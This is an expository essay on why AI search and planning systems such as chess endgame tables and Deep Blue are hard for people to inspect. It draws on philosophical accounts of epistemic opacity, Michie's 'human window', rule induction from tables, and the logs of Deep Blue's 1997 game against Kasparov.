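# Opacity in AI Search and Planning Systems: Its Sources and Its Effect on Human Inspection

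## What opacity means and how search works

A system is opaque to a person who cannot explain its output, even with access to its workings. In artificial intelligence (AI), the word is mostly applied to neural networks, whose workings consist of millions or billions of numbers. But some of the oldest AI programs, which contain no neural network, can be opaque too. These programs use search, which means they work through what could follow from an action, often many steps ahead, before selecting it. Engineers have used search to play chess and to plan a Mars rover's daily activities, and the people who relied on the results could not always say why the program had selected a particular move or plan.

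Writers on AI often sort programs by how they store information. A symbolic program uses discrete items with a stated meaning, such as rules, board positions or logical formulas. A sub-symbolic program uses many numbers that have no stated meaning individually. The standard example is a neural network's weights, which are adjusted during training. Whether a program is symbolic or sub-symbolic does not by itself determine whether people can understand it.

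### White boxes and black boxes

Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2024) state this assumption plainly in *Towards eXplicitly eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*. They call symbolic AI "a completely transparent white box" because each symbol represents a specific concept, and they call sub-symbolic AI a black box because people cannot trace the causes of its decisions. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, quoted in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), is more careful, contrasting deep learning with a decision tree that "would be transparent, even if it might be complex".

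The phrase "even if it might be complex" hides a problem. Kalmykov and Kalmykov list combinatorial explosion among the barriers that have held symbolic AI back for half a century, since the options can multiply until an exhaustive search would outlast the universe. They treat this as a problem of computing time, but it also makes a search harder for a reader to understand. Their account of understanding makes that easy to miss, because they define understanding a decision as being able to reproduce it logically "in our imagination, in text, or in a computer". A computer, however, can rerun a search through a billion positions without anybody understanding it any better.

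John Wentworth challenges the common view by arguing that models with readable labels are harder to interpret than they look. His post on the forum LessWrong, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, uses a small causal model in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the model, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, and either of these can make a pavement wet and slippery. The model looks very readable, but mostly because of its labels. If "season" and "sprinkler" are replaced with random strings, the mathematics still works and most of the readability is gone. Wentworth sees interpretability as the job of connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world, and checking that a node labelled "tree" really tracks trees is, in his view, no easier than checking a neuron.

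A commenter under the post accepts its point but objects to its title. The commenter argues that a neural network that needs 5,000 parameters is obviously harder to interpret than a probabilistic model that needs five unlabelled ones, but that if the numbers are a quadrillion and a trillion, neither is interpretable and the comparison hardly matters. The commenter would have accepted the weaker claim that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

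Wentworth's argument about labels is weaker for games and planning. *Intersymbolic AI* (2024) points out that each action in these domains has a clear meaning and effect. If a programmer renamed the white king "token 17" in a chess program, a patient reader could still identify it from the rules, because token 17 moves one square at a time and the game ends when it cannot escape capture. The labels in a search program are therefore mostly accurate, but the commenter's worry about numbers still applies.

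### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, by the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys (2009), gave the definition that most later writers start from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Which elements are relevant can vary between people. Humphreys notes that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to write down.

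Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, programs that calculate step by step how a mathematical model behaves. Before the 1940s, he argues, scientists could not automate the process of applying a theory so thoroughly that parts of it became inaccessible to them. One of his two turning points is the first use on electronic computers of Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity from random samples. According to a March 2026 essay on the blog Crooked Timber, Humphreys saw about thirty years ago that early neural networks raised a question physicists had already faced with simulations, some of which they used even though they were inscrutable in practice.

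Humphreys's definition makes opacity a relation between a process and a person, and several later distinctions depend on who that person is. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds. Opacity is "shallow" when, for example, a bank's customer does not know why the system refused a credit card but the bank could find out, "standard" when the experts do not know either, and "deep" when they could not possibly know. Müller ties standard opacity to machine learning, though its definition does not require this. In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell divided opacity by cause: an owner may keep the workings secret, the reader may lack the training to follow them, or the scale and character of the method may defeat even a trained reader with full access. Burrell attributes the last kind to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands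 of human-scale reasoning". Disclosure can address secrecy and hiring an expert can address a lack of training, but neither helps much with this mismatch.

Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* focuses on opacity that affects skilled people, and distinguishes three kinds of knowledge they may lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm. Genetic programming, which breeds programs by random mutation and selection, can produce code whose overall procedure nobody can state. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists discovered errors in two standard software packages only when they ran the same calculation in both and compared the answers. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, which people may lack when cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of a telescope hanging from a balloon.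 Creel holds that a person can have any one of these without the others.

Creel also disputes Humphreys's description of opaque computations as too fast and too complex for people to follow. She argues that speed doesn't make a computation opaque, since even a trivial sum happens too fast to watch and anyone can read the log afterwards. Length is a real obstacle, because checking every line of a long computation might take more than a lifetime. But even someone who has followed every step may still not see how the steps combine to produce the result, or how much each contributed.

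A textbook chess program does well on Creel's first two standards because students can learn the algorithm in an afternoon and the code can be short. A run of the program, however, is long.

### What makes a model opaque

Anders Søgaard has tried to determine by argument which properties of a neural network cause its opacity, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites his work as a detailed evaluation of the question. He distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A model is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how the training data led to the model's parameters. He then tests five properties that writers have blamed for opacity. For each one, he starts with a small model that everybody finds transparent, such as a decision tree (a nested series of if–else questions),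 adds the property, and considers whether the model becomes opaque.

| Property | Meaning | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | continuous values instead of discrete ones | No | No |
| Non-linearity | outputs that are not simple weighted sums of inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | parameters without a defined meaning | No | No |
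| Incrementality | training on small batches, in a particular order | No | Yes, unless the order makes no difference to the final model |

Søgaard's conclusion about instrumentality directly contradicts the white-box view, since "sub-symbolic" more or less refers to parameters without a defined meaning. Søgaard argues that people handle compound quantities all the time. Mass is volume times density, and a small decision tree that includes a question about mass is still easy to read. If a compound of several thousand variables baffles people, the cause is the number of variables. Size, by contrast, is enough by itself to make a model opaque. No reader can follow a decision tree with a million nested questions, even if each question is in plain words.

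Søgaard also proposes a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque, but concedes that he has not proved size is the only cause. The test also relies on intuition, because nobody measured whether readers understood the altered models. A more specific problem for search is that Søgaard measures size in parameters, and a search program may have hardly any parameters but still become enormous when it runs.

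### Search trees and minimax

A *state* is a complete description of a situation. In chess, it includes the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is, and the history of moves, because the right to castle depends on that history (Hsu, 2025, *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, university lecture). An *action* leads from one state to another. A *search tree* starts from the present state, called the root, and adds every legal action, then every action that could follow. Its branching points are states, and its branches are actions. The *branching factor* is the average number of actions per state, and the *depth* is the number of actions from the root to the end of a line.

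Chess programs can seldom search to the end of the game. They stop somewhere and apply an *evaluation function*, which scores a state without looking any further. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, combined such a function with the *minimax* rule: assume that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for you, and pick the move that leaves you best off under that assumption. If $f$ is the evaluation function and $s$ a state, the value $V(s)$ is

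- $f(s)$ where the search stops;
- the largest value among the next states, if the program is to move;
- the smallest value among the next states, if the opponent is to move.

Suppose the program can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. High scores are good for the program.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | +9 |
| A | a2 | −2 |
| B | b1 | +1 |
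| B | b2 | +2 |

Move A could score +9, but the opponent will answer with a2, so A is worth −2. Move B is worth +1, the smaller of its two scores. The program plays B, and the predicted reply is b1. Chess programmers call this predicted line of play the principal variation.

Here the tree is also a complete explanation. To somebody who asks "why not A?", the answer is a2. To justify B in full one needs that reply and both replies to B, three of the four scores; the tempting +9 plays no part. (Human players offer nothing so convenient. Their search trees are unobservable, as *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) notes, and psychologists have to infer them from the moves.)

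The same argument quickly becomes unmanageable in larger trees. A tree with branching factor $b$ and depth $d$ has $b^d$ end states. Chess has a branching factor of about 35 and Go about 250, so eight moves of chess, four by each side, lead to some 2.25 trillion end states. A justification can skip most of them. To show that the chosen move is good, it must cover every reply by the opponent but only one good answer to each. To show that another move is no better, it needs only one strong reply, but must then cover everything the program could try next. For even depths, this requires at least $2b^{d/2}-b^{d/2-1}$ end states, which is three in the example above. For chess at depth eight it is nearly three million, and although every item in the justification is symbolic and exact, the reader would still have to trust the evaluation function on each end state.

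### Four candidate sources

When people cannot understand a search system, they usually blame how it represents information. In later work, Humphreys wrote of the "representational opacity" of neural networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains that a network's content is implicit and spread over many units, and that often nobody knows how to work out what it refers to. The board and the moves in a chess program do not have this problem, but the program's evaluation function can use a neural network.

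Another possible source of opacity is the size of the search, along with the granularity of its steps. *CogniPlay* (2025) observes that machines process millions of board states per second, while human players discard most of the tree by intuition. Human players also think in larger steps. A player may reason "exchange queens, then win the endgame", where a program searches the same play one move at a time. The finer the steps, the more of them a person must follow to see the point. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody would know how to find turbulence or temperature in it.

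Some programs evaluate an action by sampling its possible continuations at random rather than searching them exhaustively. Monte Carlo tree search is the best-known method of this kind. In the small tree above, a program that sampled the opponent's replies with equal probability would score A at about 3.5 and B at about 1.5, and would choose A. Practical methods favour the stronger replies to avoid this mistake. When a program chooses by sampling, an inspector cannot point to a single reply as the reason, only to an average, which may differ on a second run.

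The remaining possible cause of opacity is distance from human concepts. A program might be exact, symbolic and fairly small, and still take steps that people have no words for. The AI researcher Donald Michie had this concern when he wrote about a "human window", his name for programs that a person can both understand and carry out. This distance may not be a separate cause. If Søgaard's hypothesis is right, the distance prevents people from shrinking a large system to a size they can handle, but never makes a small system opaque.

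### What inspection is for

Whether a system counts as opaque also depends on what the person wants from it. *Update Opacity* (2026) adopts the view that the meaning of "opacity" varies with users' purposes and characteristics. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, writes that people often lack a common standard for which elements of a process are relevant. For search systems, the purposes mostly fall into four kinds.

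People inspect a system for different purposes, and it can serve one but not another. An operator may want to predict what the system will do in a new situation. A programmer wants to find errors. Creel counts this among the main reasons to value transparency, since there is often no other way to verify a computed result. Somebody who has to act on one answer may care only whether it is right, and can sometimes check that without knowing how the program reached it. A scientist or a chess player may hope to learn something. Creel quotes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who doubted that a neural network for sorting particle collisions would be much use for "providing insight into new physics", however well it sorted them. In the example of move B, the three scores prove the choice correct, given the evaluation function, but they don't help anyone predict the program's next game.

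Most people will never read the search tree or the weights. They will read an explanation, so it matters whether the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it reports what produced the decision. In 2020, the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Language models' explanations can be fluent and persuasive but still leave out the computations that influenced the output, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). One test of an explanation is whether people can use it to predict what the model will do, a property that the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists as counterfactual simulatability.

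Measuring faithfulness directly is harder, and the existing measures disagree, but two requirements seem secure. First, an explanation has to make a definite claim about the model before anyone can assess it, because *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats faithfulness as a form of accuracy. Second, the explanation must be able to fail the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a 2018 study of methods that kept producing the same explanations after the researchers had replaced a network's weights with random numbers, which means those explanations could not have been about the network.

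Both requirements are easy to meet in a small search tree. "The program rejected A because of a2" is a definite claim that anyone can test by changing the score after a2 from −2 to +2. Move A is then worth 2 and B is worth 1, so the program switches to A, as the explanation implies. "B is the more solid move" might convince a chess player just as well, but no change to the scores could show it to be wrong.

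## Chess endgame tables: perfect answers without reasons

A chess program needs an evaluation function only because it has to stop searching before the game ends. When just a few pieces are left, a computer can work out the result of every possible position in advance and store the results in an endgame table, or tablebase. A program that consults one plays these positions without mistakes, and it uses neither a neural network nor random samples. In 1977 two strong players tried to beat such a program from winning positions and failed, and its author could not tell them what ideas lay behind its defence.

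### Working backwards from checkmate

The author was Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, better known for the Unix operating system. His table covered king and queen against king and rook, an ending that the queen's side nearly always wins with correct play. Thompson explained the method to the chess journalist Frederic Friedel in a parked car in New Jersey, and Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, retells it. If White has the queen, it works like this:

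1. List every legal arrangement of the four pieces, with White to move and with Black to move.
2. Find the positions that are checkmate for Black and mark them 0.
3. Take back one White move from each of these, in every possible way. White can mate in one from any position this produces, so mark it 1.
4. Take back one Black move from each position marked 1. Mark the resulting position 2 only if *every* legal Black move from it leads to a position that already has a mark.
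5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with higher numbers until no new positions turn up.

Steps 3 and 4 differ because White needs only one good move to win, while every Black move must lose. This is the minimax rule again, applied backwards from the end of the game. The numbers count single moves by either side, and the highest was 61, so White never needs more than 31 moves. The count stops when White mates or wins the rook, so the program must also start from winning captures, a step Friedel's outline leaves out. The computation took a mainframe half a day. Over 1.7 million of the 1.9 million positions received a number, and many of the others were draws because Black could trade the rook for the queen at once.

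To choose a move, a program looks up the position that each legal move would produce. White picks the move whose resulting position has the lowest number in the table, and Black picks the one with the highest. Each entry is symbolic, since it stands for particular pieces on particular squares, and exact, because the program that built the table examined every position instead of estimating from a sample.

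The numbers still leave out much of what a chess player means by a good position. Friedel reports that Thompson's program did not try to win a drawn position. It sometimes gave away its extra material, because the result was a draw either way.

Published accounts disagree about the size of the table. Friedel gives 1.9 million positions, while Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, give four million. Both figures may be right. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, count 462 ways to place the two kings, treating mirror images and rotations as the same. With 64 squares each for the queen and the rook, that makes 1,892,352 positions, or about 3.8 million if each is counted twice, once for each side to move.

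### Queen against rook

Thompson presented his program at a conference in Toronto in 1977. He invited Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, to win with the queen against the program's rook. Masters could ordinarily count on winning this ending against any human opponent. Michie and Johnston report that both men failed after many attempts, although every position they faced was a win for them. Players learn to keep the king and rook together in this ending, because the rook needs the king's protection. The program separated them repeatedly, whenever that postponed defeat the longest.

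Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind these moves, but the program could provide only the table's entries. Thompson could not explain the strategy either, because he had written the procedure that filled the table and had not chosen any of the moves. He could have described the procedure, but that would not have explained the purpose of the rook's moves to a player.

Thompson could have explained the rook's move away from the king by saying that no other move would have delayed the loss longer. This explanation is faithful, but it doesn't help with the next position.

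Friedel's account of Walter Browne, a grandmaster and three times US champion, supports the Toronto story. Browne started from one of only two positions that require the full 31 moves, and could not win in 50. (A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.) Friedel places this in the early 1980s, but Rubery, in his newspaper column *MARK RUBERY CHESS*, dates it to 1978 and describes a rematch that Friedel omits. Browne prepared better for it and won, capturing the rook on move 50. In a forum post in *Browne v Belle*, DavidMMIX also gives 1978, and says that Browne conceded the first game after 45 moves.

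The rematch shows that people could learn to win this ending. Browne needed 50 moves where perfect play never needs more than 31, so his method was good enough to win but wasn't the table's. Friedel also tells of the 14-year-old Peter Leko, later a grandmaster, who failed against the computer one evening, worked out a strategy in his head in bed, and beat it in the morning. Friedel calls Leko's play flawless but doesn't give the moves. Still, there seems to be a winning strategy simple enough for a person to remember, though nobody could read it off the table and players had to work it out for themselves.

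### The human window

Donald Michie thought the Toronto games revealed a general problem with how programs divide work between memory and calculation. A table uses a lot of memory and almost no calculation, while a program that contains only the rules of chess and searches to the end of the game before each move does the reverse. Michie and Johnston call the table too "shallow" for people to understand because it gives too little information, and the search too "deep" because it gives too much. They estimate that the brain makes about 18 simple discriminations a second during intellectual work. At one discrimination per position, a person would need more than 15 hours without a break to read through a search of a million positions.

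van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, separate two abilities that are easy to confuse. A person can *carry out* the table: print it like a telephone directory, look up the position and play the move. But the entry gives no hint of how the move helps, and may even look like a blunder. The bare search program is easy to *understand* and to check, since it consists of the rules and the principle that what is good for one player is bad for the other. Nobody could carry it out, because a person loses track after a few layers of moves and replies. Michie's human window lies between these extremes, where the two abilities overlap.

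Van Emden and Vellino describe four ways to program queen against rook:

| Program | What it stores | How it finds a move | Can people understand it? | Can people carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | a move for every position | one look-up | No | Yes |
| Full search | the rules of chess | follows the whole game tree | Yes | No |
| Rules for moves | a move for each class of positions | tests the position's features | Yes, if the features make sense to people | Yes |
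| Rules for subgames | a goal for each class of positions | searches only as far as the goal | Yes | Yes |

The third program starts from the table, groups the positions that require the same move, and looks for features they share. For the fourth, a chess expert divides the ending into stages, each with a goal such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Each search then only has to reach the next goal, which greatly reduces the work. If each position had ten legal moves, one search twelve moves deep would reach a trillion end states, while three searches four moves deep would reach 30,000 in total.

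Van Emden and Vellino also argue that, because memory and processing both cost money, a program that uses a moderate amount of each should be cheaper than either extreme. They find it curious that introducing human concepts should save money. They concede that this applies only to an idealised market, because even the cheapest real computer can now hold the whole table. A program halfway between a table and a search can still fall outside the human window, because data compression can produce one of moderate size and speed that groups positions by features no person would recognise. Van Emden and Vellino did not test their classification on readers.

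### The Hoogovens steel mill

Michie studied chess endings because he expected the same problem in factories, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, where a person has to supervise a machine and sometimes overrule it. His main example was a highly automated mill for rolling hot steel strip, which the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens opened at IJmuiden in 1975. The managers expected productivity to rise, but it fell. Consultants from the British Steel Corporation found that the operators did not fully understand the control theory in the computer's programs. The operators did not intervene until something was obviously going wrong, too late to prevent the loss of output, and they sometimes left the control stations unmanned.

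Van Emden and Vellino give a somewhat different version, which they describe as rough. In it, Hoogovens first let the computer run the mill alone, then brought the operators back with the power to override it. The operators were tempted to interfere when the system was working as intended, and after they learned not to, they also failed to intervene when they should have. In both versions, the operators could not tell good control from a malfunction, much as Berliner and Day could not tell whether a strange rook move was a blunder.

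The case is less clear-cut as evidence about programs, because the mill's designers had enclosed the steel's path and the operators could not see what they were rolling. Poor displays and a hidden production line might have caused much of the trouble even with a simple control program. The consultants recommended both putting the operators in closer touch with the process and giving them displays that would help them predict performance and "understand the decisions being taken by the automation" (quoted in Shapiro, 1983, *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*).

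Michie and Johnston did not demand this of every program. If a program scheduled a job better than a human project director could, they saw little reason for the director to examine how it worked. They wanted programs to stay within the human window when a task was so difficult that people and machines had to solve it together, or when lives or the economy depended on it. For such uses, they were willing to sacrifice some performance.

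### Can an expert learn principles from a table?

Michie's group in Glasgow tested whether a person with enough skill and patience could find the ideas missing from a table. They chose two bishops against a knight, which has about 64 times as many positions as queen against rook. Thompson's table showed that the bishops win even against a set-up named after the analysts Kling and Horwitz, which endgame books had listed as a draw.

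The subject was John Roycroft, editor of the endgame magazine *EG*, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar. For each position, the group's tables recorded only whether White, to move, could win, and in how many moves. They contained no themes or plans, so Roycroft had to supply these himself. He worked out a five-phase description of the win from a published example of best play. The researchers later tested how well he could play the ending.

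Michie and Hayes-Michie credit Roycroft with "at least partial mastery" of the larger ending. Their summary gives no scores, and one man's result can't show how far other experts would get. His result does suggest that the method of storage doesn't determine whether a person can master an ending. Thompson built both tables in much the same way, yet Leko apparently needed one night for the smaller ending, while Roycroft, a leading specialist, never fully mastered the larger one.

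The group then moved on to queen against two bishops, which it expected to be harder still. Roycroft sent thirteen grandmasters a single line of perfect play, 71 moves long, and asked them to describe its main features or divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie suggest that the others were awed by the problem's complexity, but the grandmasters may also have had ordinary reasons for ignoring a long, unpaid questionnaire. Their task was also harder than Roycroft's, because he could query the whole table while they had only one line to study.

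### Turning tables into rules

A computer can also compress the table into rules that people can read. Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie in Edinburgh, tried this on two endings for his doctorate. A chess expert first lists features that might matter, such as whether White can safely capture the rook. Each position then becomes a short row of feature values, labelled "won" or "not won". Many positions produce the same row, and if two of them have different labels, the expert has missed a feature and must add one.

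Shapiro fed these rows to ID3, Ross Quinlan's algorithm for building decision trees. ID3 builds a tree from a few rows, adds some of the rows that the tree gets wrong, and builds a new tree, repeating this until no errors are left. Shapiro's harder ending was king and pawn against king and rook, with the pawn one step from promotion and White to move. Its 209,718 legal positions reduced to 3,196 different rows, and 175 of these were enough to build a tree that gives the right verdict for every position.

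Shapiro objected that the rules from earlier work of this kind were opaque to the user. To fix this, he had the expert split the problem into smaller ones before the computer built any decision trees. The rook ending became nine linked trees, which together were completely accurate. Several of them dealt with ideas that chess players already use, such as a double attack or a threatened checkmate. Shapiro wanted a rule that a person could both understand and check mentally against any position, which is the same idea as Michie's human window.

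These results are some evidence against Søgaard's hypothesis that no small model is opaque. Shapiro saw a need to break up a correct tree built from 175 examples, even though it was tiny compared with the table and its features had chess meanings. Søgaard could answer that such a tree is not small for a human reader, and the benefit of dividing it into nine parts supports that answer.

Shapiro's rules omit information that the tables contain. A player can use the rules to find out whether White wins, but not how quickly or with which move. The rules also relied heavily on human expertise. For the rook ending, Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, supplied the examples, and Shapiro used a table only to check the result, so the knowledge came more from an expert than from the table.

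Michie's colleague Stephen Muggleton tried to automate the expert's part as well, with a program called CIGOL that proposes new concepts. Its test problem was to recognise illegal positions with two kings and a rook, such as those where the kings stand next to each other. Given two positions with the rook on the same square, one with the kings on c4 and d5 and the other with them on c5 and d6, CIGOL first suggested that every position with the kings on those two files and the rook on that square was illegal. The user rejected this. CIGOL then proposed an unnamed relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and the user named it "adjacent".

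A chess player would recognise this concept at once, but so far it covered only two pairs of numbers, and a person had to reject the bad suggestion and name the good one. When the program accepted all its own suggestions, it usually adopted some that were false. Michie and Hayes-Michie acknowledged that they had started with easy cases. Tables have meanwhile grown much faster than rules. By 2018 they covered all endings with up to seven pieces, about 500 trillion positions, and Friedel describes programs' play in these endings as "completely incomprehensible".

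### Storage or search?

One fair objection is that a table is storage, not search, so it explains little about why search is hard to inspect. When the program moves, it compares a handful of stored numbers. Anyone can see which entries it read, so in Creel's terms its run is almost perfectly transparent.

However, those entries are the results of an earlier search, and there is no sharp boundary between a program that searches and one that looks up its moves. Suppose a full-search program for queen against rook starts saving each result to avoid recalculating it, a technique that van Emden and Vellino credit to Michie. With more memory it saves more and searches less until it becomes a look-up table, and its moves can stay the same throughout. Berliner and Day would have found the rook's wanderings just as strange if the program had calculated them during play.

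Storing the answers also doesn't destroy the reasons that a search would have found. Someone who asks "why not keep the rook beside the king?" can make that move on a board, look up White's best reply, try each of Black's answers, and continue until the rook is captured. This rebuilds the relevant part of the search tree from the table and gives the same sort of contrastive explanation as the four-score example in the previous section. The explanation is longer, though, because it may have to cover every reply by Black for 31 moves.

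## Deep Blue: a readable program with billions of steps

Someone who doubts a move from an endgame table can play the alternatives through to the end. No such table exists for the middle of a chess game, so a program has to search as far as it can and then estimate the outcome. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997, played this way. It had no neural network, and people had designed its rules, so it is often cited as a machine whose reasoning an expert can follow.

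*Public Constitutional AI* calls Deep Blue a "classic expert system" made of if-then rules and decision trees, and says a grandmaster can trace the logic of a Deep Blue decision "step-by-step". It contrasts Deep Blue with AlphaGo, a Go program built on neural networks, whose workings no Go champion can read.

The footnotes to this passage cite a 2019 opinion piece on the Forbes website by Adam Rogers, who says Deep Blue had a library of "Bayesian networks, or decision trees". The machine's designers describe no such library. Rogers's claim is also weaker than the one in the passage. He writes that the programmers, who had built the machine, could work out afterwards why it had chosen a move but could not fully predict its play.

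### How Deep Blue chose a move

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built Deep Blue, describe the machine in *Deep Blue* (2001). The machine had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips that could only play chess. The processors searched the first few moves of each line and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched a little further and scored the positions they reached. In the 1997 match, the machine examined an average of about 126 million positions a second, or about 23 billion in three minutes.

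The evaluation function was built into the chips' circuits. It recognised over 8,000 features of a position, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated patterns around the king, and the team set most of the features' values by hand. These features are the closest thing in Deep Blue to the if-then rules of an expert system, but they score positions rather than recommend moves. The position being scored is usually many moves ahead and never arises in the game.

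Deep Blue also searched some lines much further than others. If a player had only one good reply, for example, the program could extend the search along that line. These *selective extensions* helped it find long forced sequences. As a result, anyone who wants to know why the program searched one line further than another has to look at which moves were forced along the way.

Some moves hardly depended on the search. In the second game of the match, Deep Blue's first nine moves came from an opening book, a stored list of moves. For the next ten or so, it relied on an "extended book", which scored moves using a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games. A grandmaster who traced one of these moves back to its source would find what other grandmasters had played.

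### Alpha-beta pruning

Deep Blue's search followed the minimax rule, but applying the rule to every line would waste most of the program's time. Like nearly all chess programs, Deep Blue used *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips lines that cannot affect the result. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, demonstrates this method on a tree with eight end states, each reached after the program moves, the opponent replies, and the program moves again.

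| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Scores of the program's two next moves |
|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | 5, 4 |
| A | a2 | 6, 1 |
| B | b1 | 9, 7 |
| B | b2 | 3, 2 |

The search goes through the table in order:

1. After A and a1, the program would pick the 5, so a1 is worth 5.
2. After A and a2, the first score is 6. The opponent can already hold the program to 5 with a1 and will therefore avoid a2. The search skips the last score in this row, and A is worth 5.
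3. After B and b1, the program would pick the 9.
4. After B and b2, it would pick the 3. The opponent would choose b2, so B is worth only 3 and the program plays A.

Alpha is the minimum score the program is already guaranteed, and beta is the maximum score the opponent can already hold it to. The search abandons a position once its value can no longer fall between the two.

This search looked at seven of the eight scores. If it had tried b2 before b1, it would have needed only five, because b2 alone makes B worse than A. Programs therefore try the most promising moves first, and they are good at picking them. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, tested strong chess and checkers programs. In positions where the search could stop early, the first move tried was enough to stop it about nine times in ten, and more often in positions higher up the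 tree.

Pruning doesn't change the value of the best move, but it reduces what an inspector can learn about the others. When the search skips a score, it has only a limit for that position, such as "a2 is worth at least 6". Marsland points out that proving a line inferior takes less computation than finding its exact value. Deep Blue's chips used this approach, with each search testing only whether a position was better than a given score. The machine would often have needed another search to determine how much worse a rejected move was.

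### The smallest possible proof

How much of the tree does a justification need if the program always tries the best move first? For a tree with $b$ moves in every position and a depth of $d$, the number of end states is at least

$$b^{\lceil d/2\rceil}+b^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-1$$

where the brackets mean that $d/2$ is rounded up in the first term and down in the second. James Slagle and John Dixon gave this bound in 1969, and Marsland credits Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore with the most elegant proof. In Marsland's tree $b$ is 2 and $d$ is 3, so the formula gives $4+2-1=5$, the number of scores that the search needs if it tries b2 first.

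The two large terms correspond to two arguments, one that the program can get at least a certain score and one that the opponent can stop it from getting more. Each argument has to cover every move by one side but only one reply to each by the other. The arguments share exactly one end state, the one at the end of the principal variation, so the formula subtracts 1 to avoid counting it twice.

Chess has about 35 moves per position, and Deep Blue could search to a depth of roughly 12, six moves by each side, in the time it had for one move. At that depth, each argument needs $35^6$, or 1,838,265,625, end states, and the two together need 3,676,531,249. The full tree has more than three quintillion, but reading even this tiny part of it would take a person about six and a half years without a break at Michie and Johnston's rate of 18 discriminations a second. Proving only that no other move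 was better, without establishing the exact score, would reduce the reading by less than 2 per cent.

The formula describes an idealised tree. In real chess, different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, and a program that recognises these repetitions can reuse its earlier result. Plaat and colleagues found that this reuse shrank the smallest tree for a chess program about fourfold at a depth of nine. If the saving were the same at depth 12, some 900 million end states would remain, which would still take more than a year and a half to read.

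Choosing the right refutations can shorten the proof further. Plaat and colleagues compare two moves that can each be enough to refute an opponent's line. One starts a series of checks and wins a queen, and the other leads to a small positional advantage. The checks leave the opponent few legal replies, so the proof stays small, while the positional move allows far more. However, Plaat and colleagues conclude that finding the smallest proof is infeasible at any serious depth, because it would mean comparing an enormous number of possible proofs whose sizes depend on one another. So even a grandmaster willing to read a very long justification could not be sure of getting the shortest one.

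The principal variation reaches only one of those 3.7 billion end states. It shows the moves the program predicts, but the reasons it rejected other moves are almost entirely in the rest of the tree. This became a practical problem in the second game against Kasparov.

### The second game and the logs

Deep Blue won the game on 4 May 1997 in 45 moves. On its 36th and 37th moves it could have won material by moving its queen to b6, which most people expected a computer to do. Instead, it exchanged a pair of pawns and then put its bishop on e4, after which Kasparov had no counterplay. Kasparov thought this too sophisticated for a machine. He alleged that a grandmaster had intervened and asked for printouts of Deep Blue's calculations. The press reported at the time that IBM's programmers agreed to seal each day's printouts but did not promise that Kasparov would ever see them. IBM later published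 the logs on its website.

Kasparov faced two of Burrell's kinds of opacity at once, because IBM was keeping records secret and the calculation was too large to read. IBM later published the logs, which dealt with the secrecy. For each move, the logs give the search depth reached, the best move found at that depth, the score and the principal variation, but not the billions of positions the program searched to produce them.

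Accounts of the log for move 36 agree that Deep Blue at first ranked the queen move highest, but that the move's score fell as the search went deeper, until the pawn exchange scored higher. This partly answers Kasparov's question, because it means the program had found the chance to win pawns. Human analysts have also found that the queen move gives Black strong counterplay by advancing a pawn to e4, which is a good reason to reject it. But the falling score cannot show whether that advance or something else in the search tree caused the program to reject the queen move.

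A later computer analysis shows how little a principal variation can reveal about why a program rejected a move. In the forum thread *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2*, Dann Corbit posted the result of a search from the position before move 37. After searching 27.7 billion positions, the program chose the same bishop move as Deep Blue and scored White as 0.82 pawns ahead. Its principal variation contains more than thirty moves, counting both sides, and many are small king and queen moves. The queen never goes to b6 in this line, so the line doesn't show what was wrong with that move.

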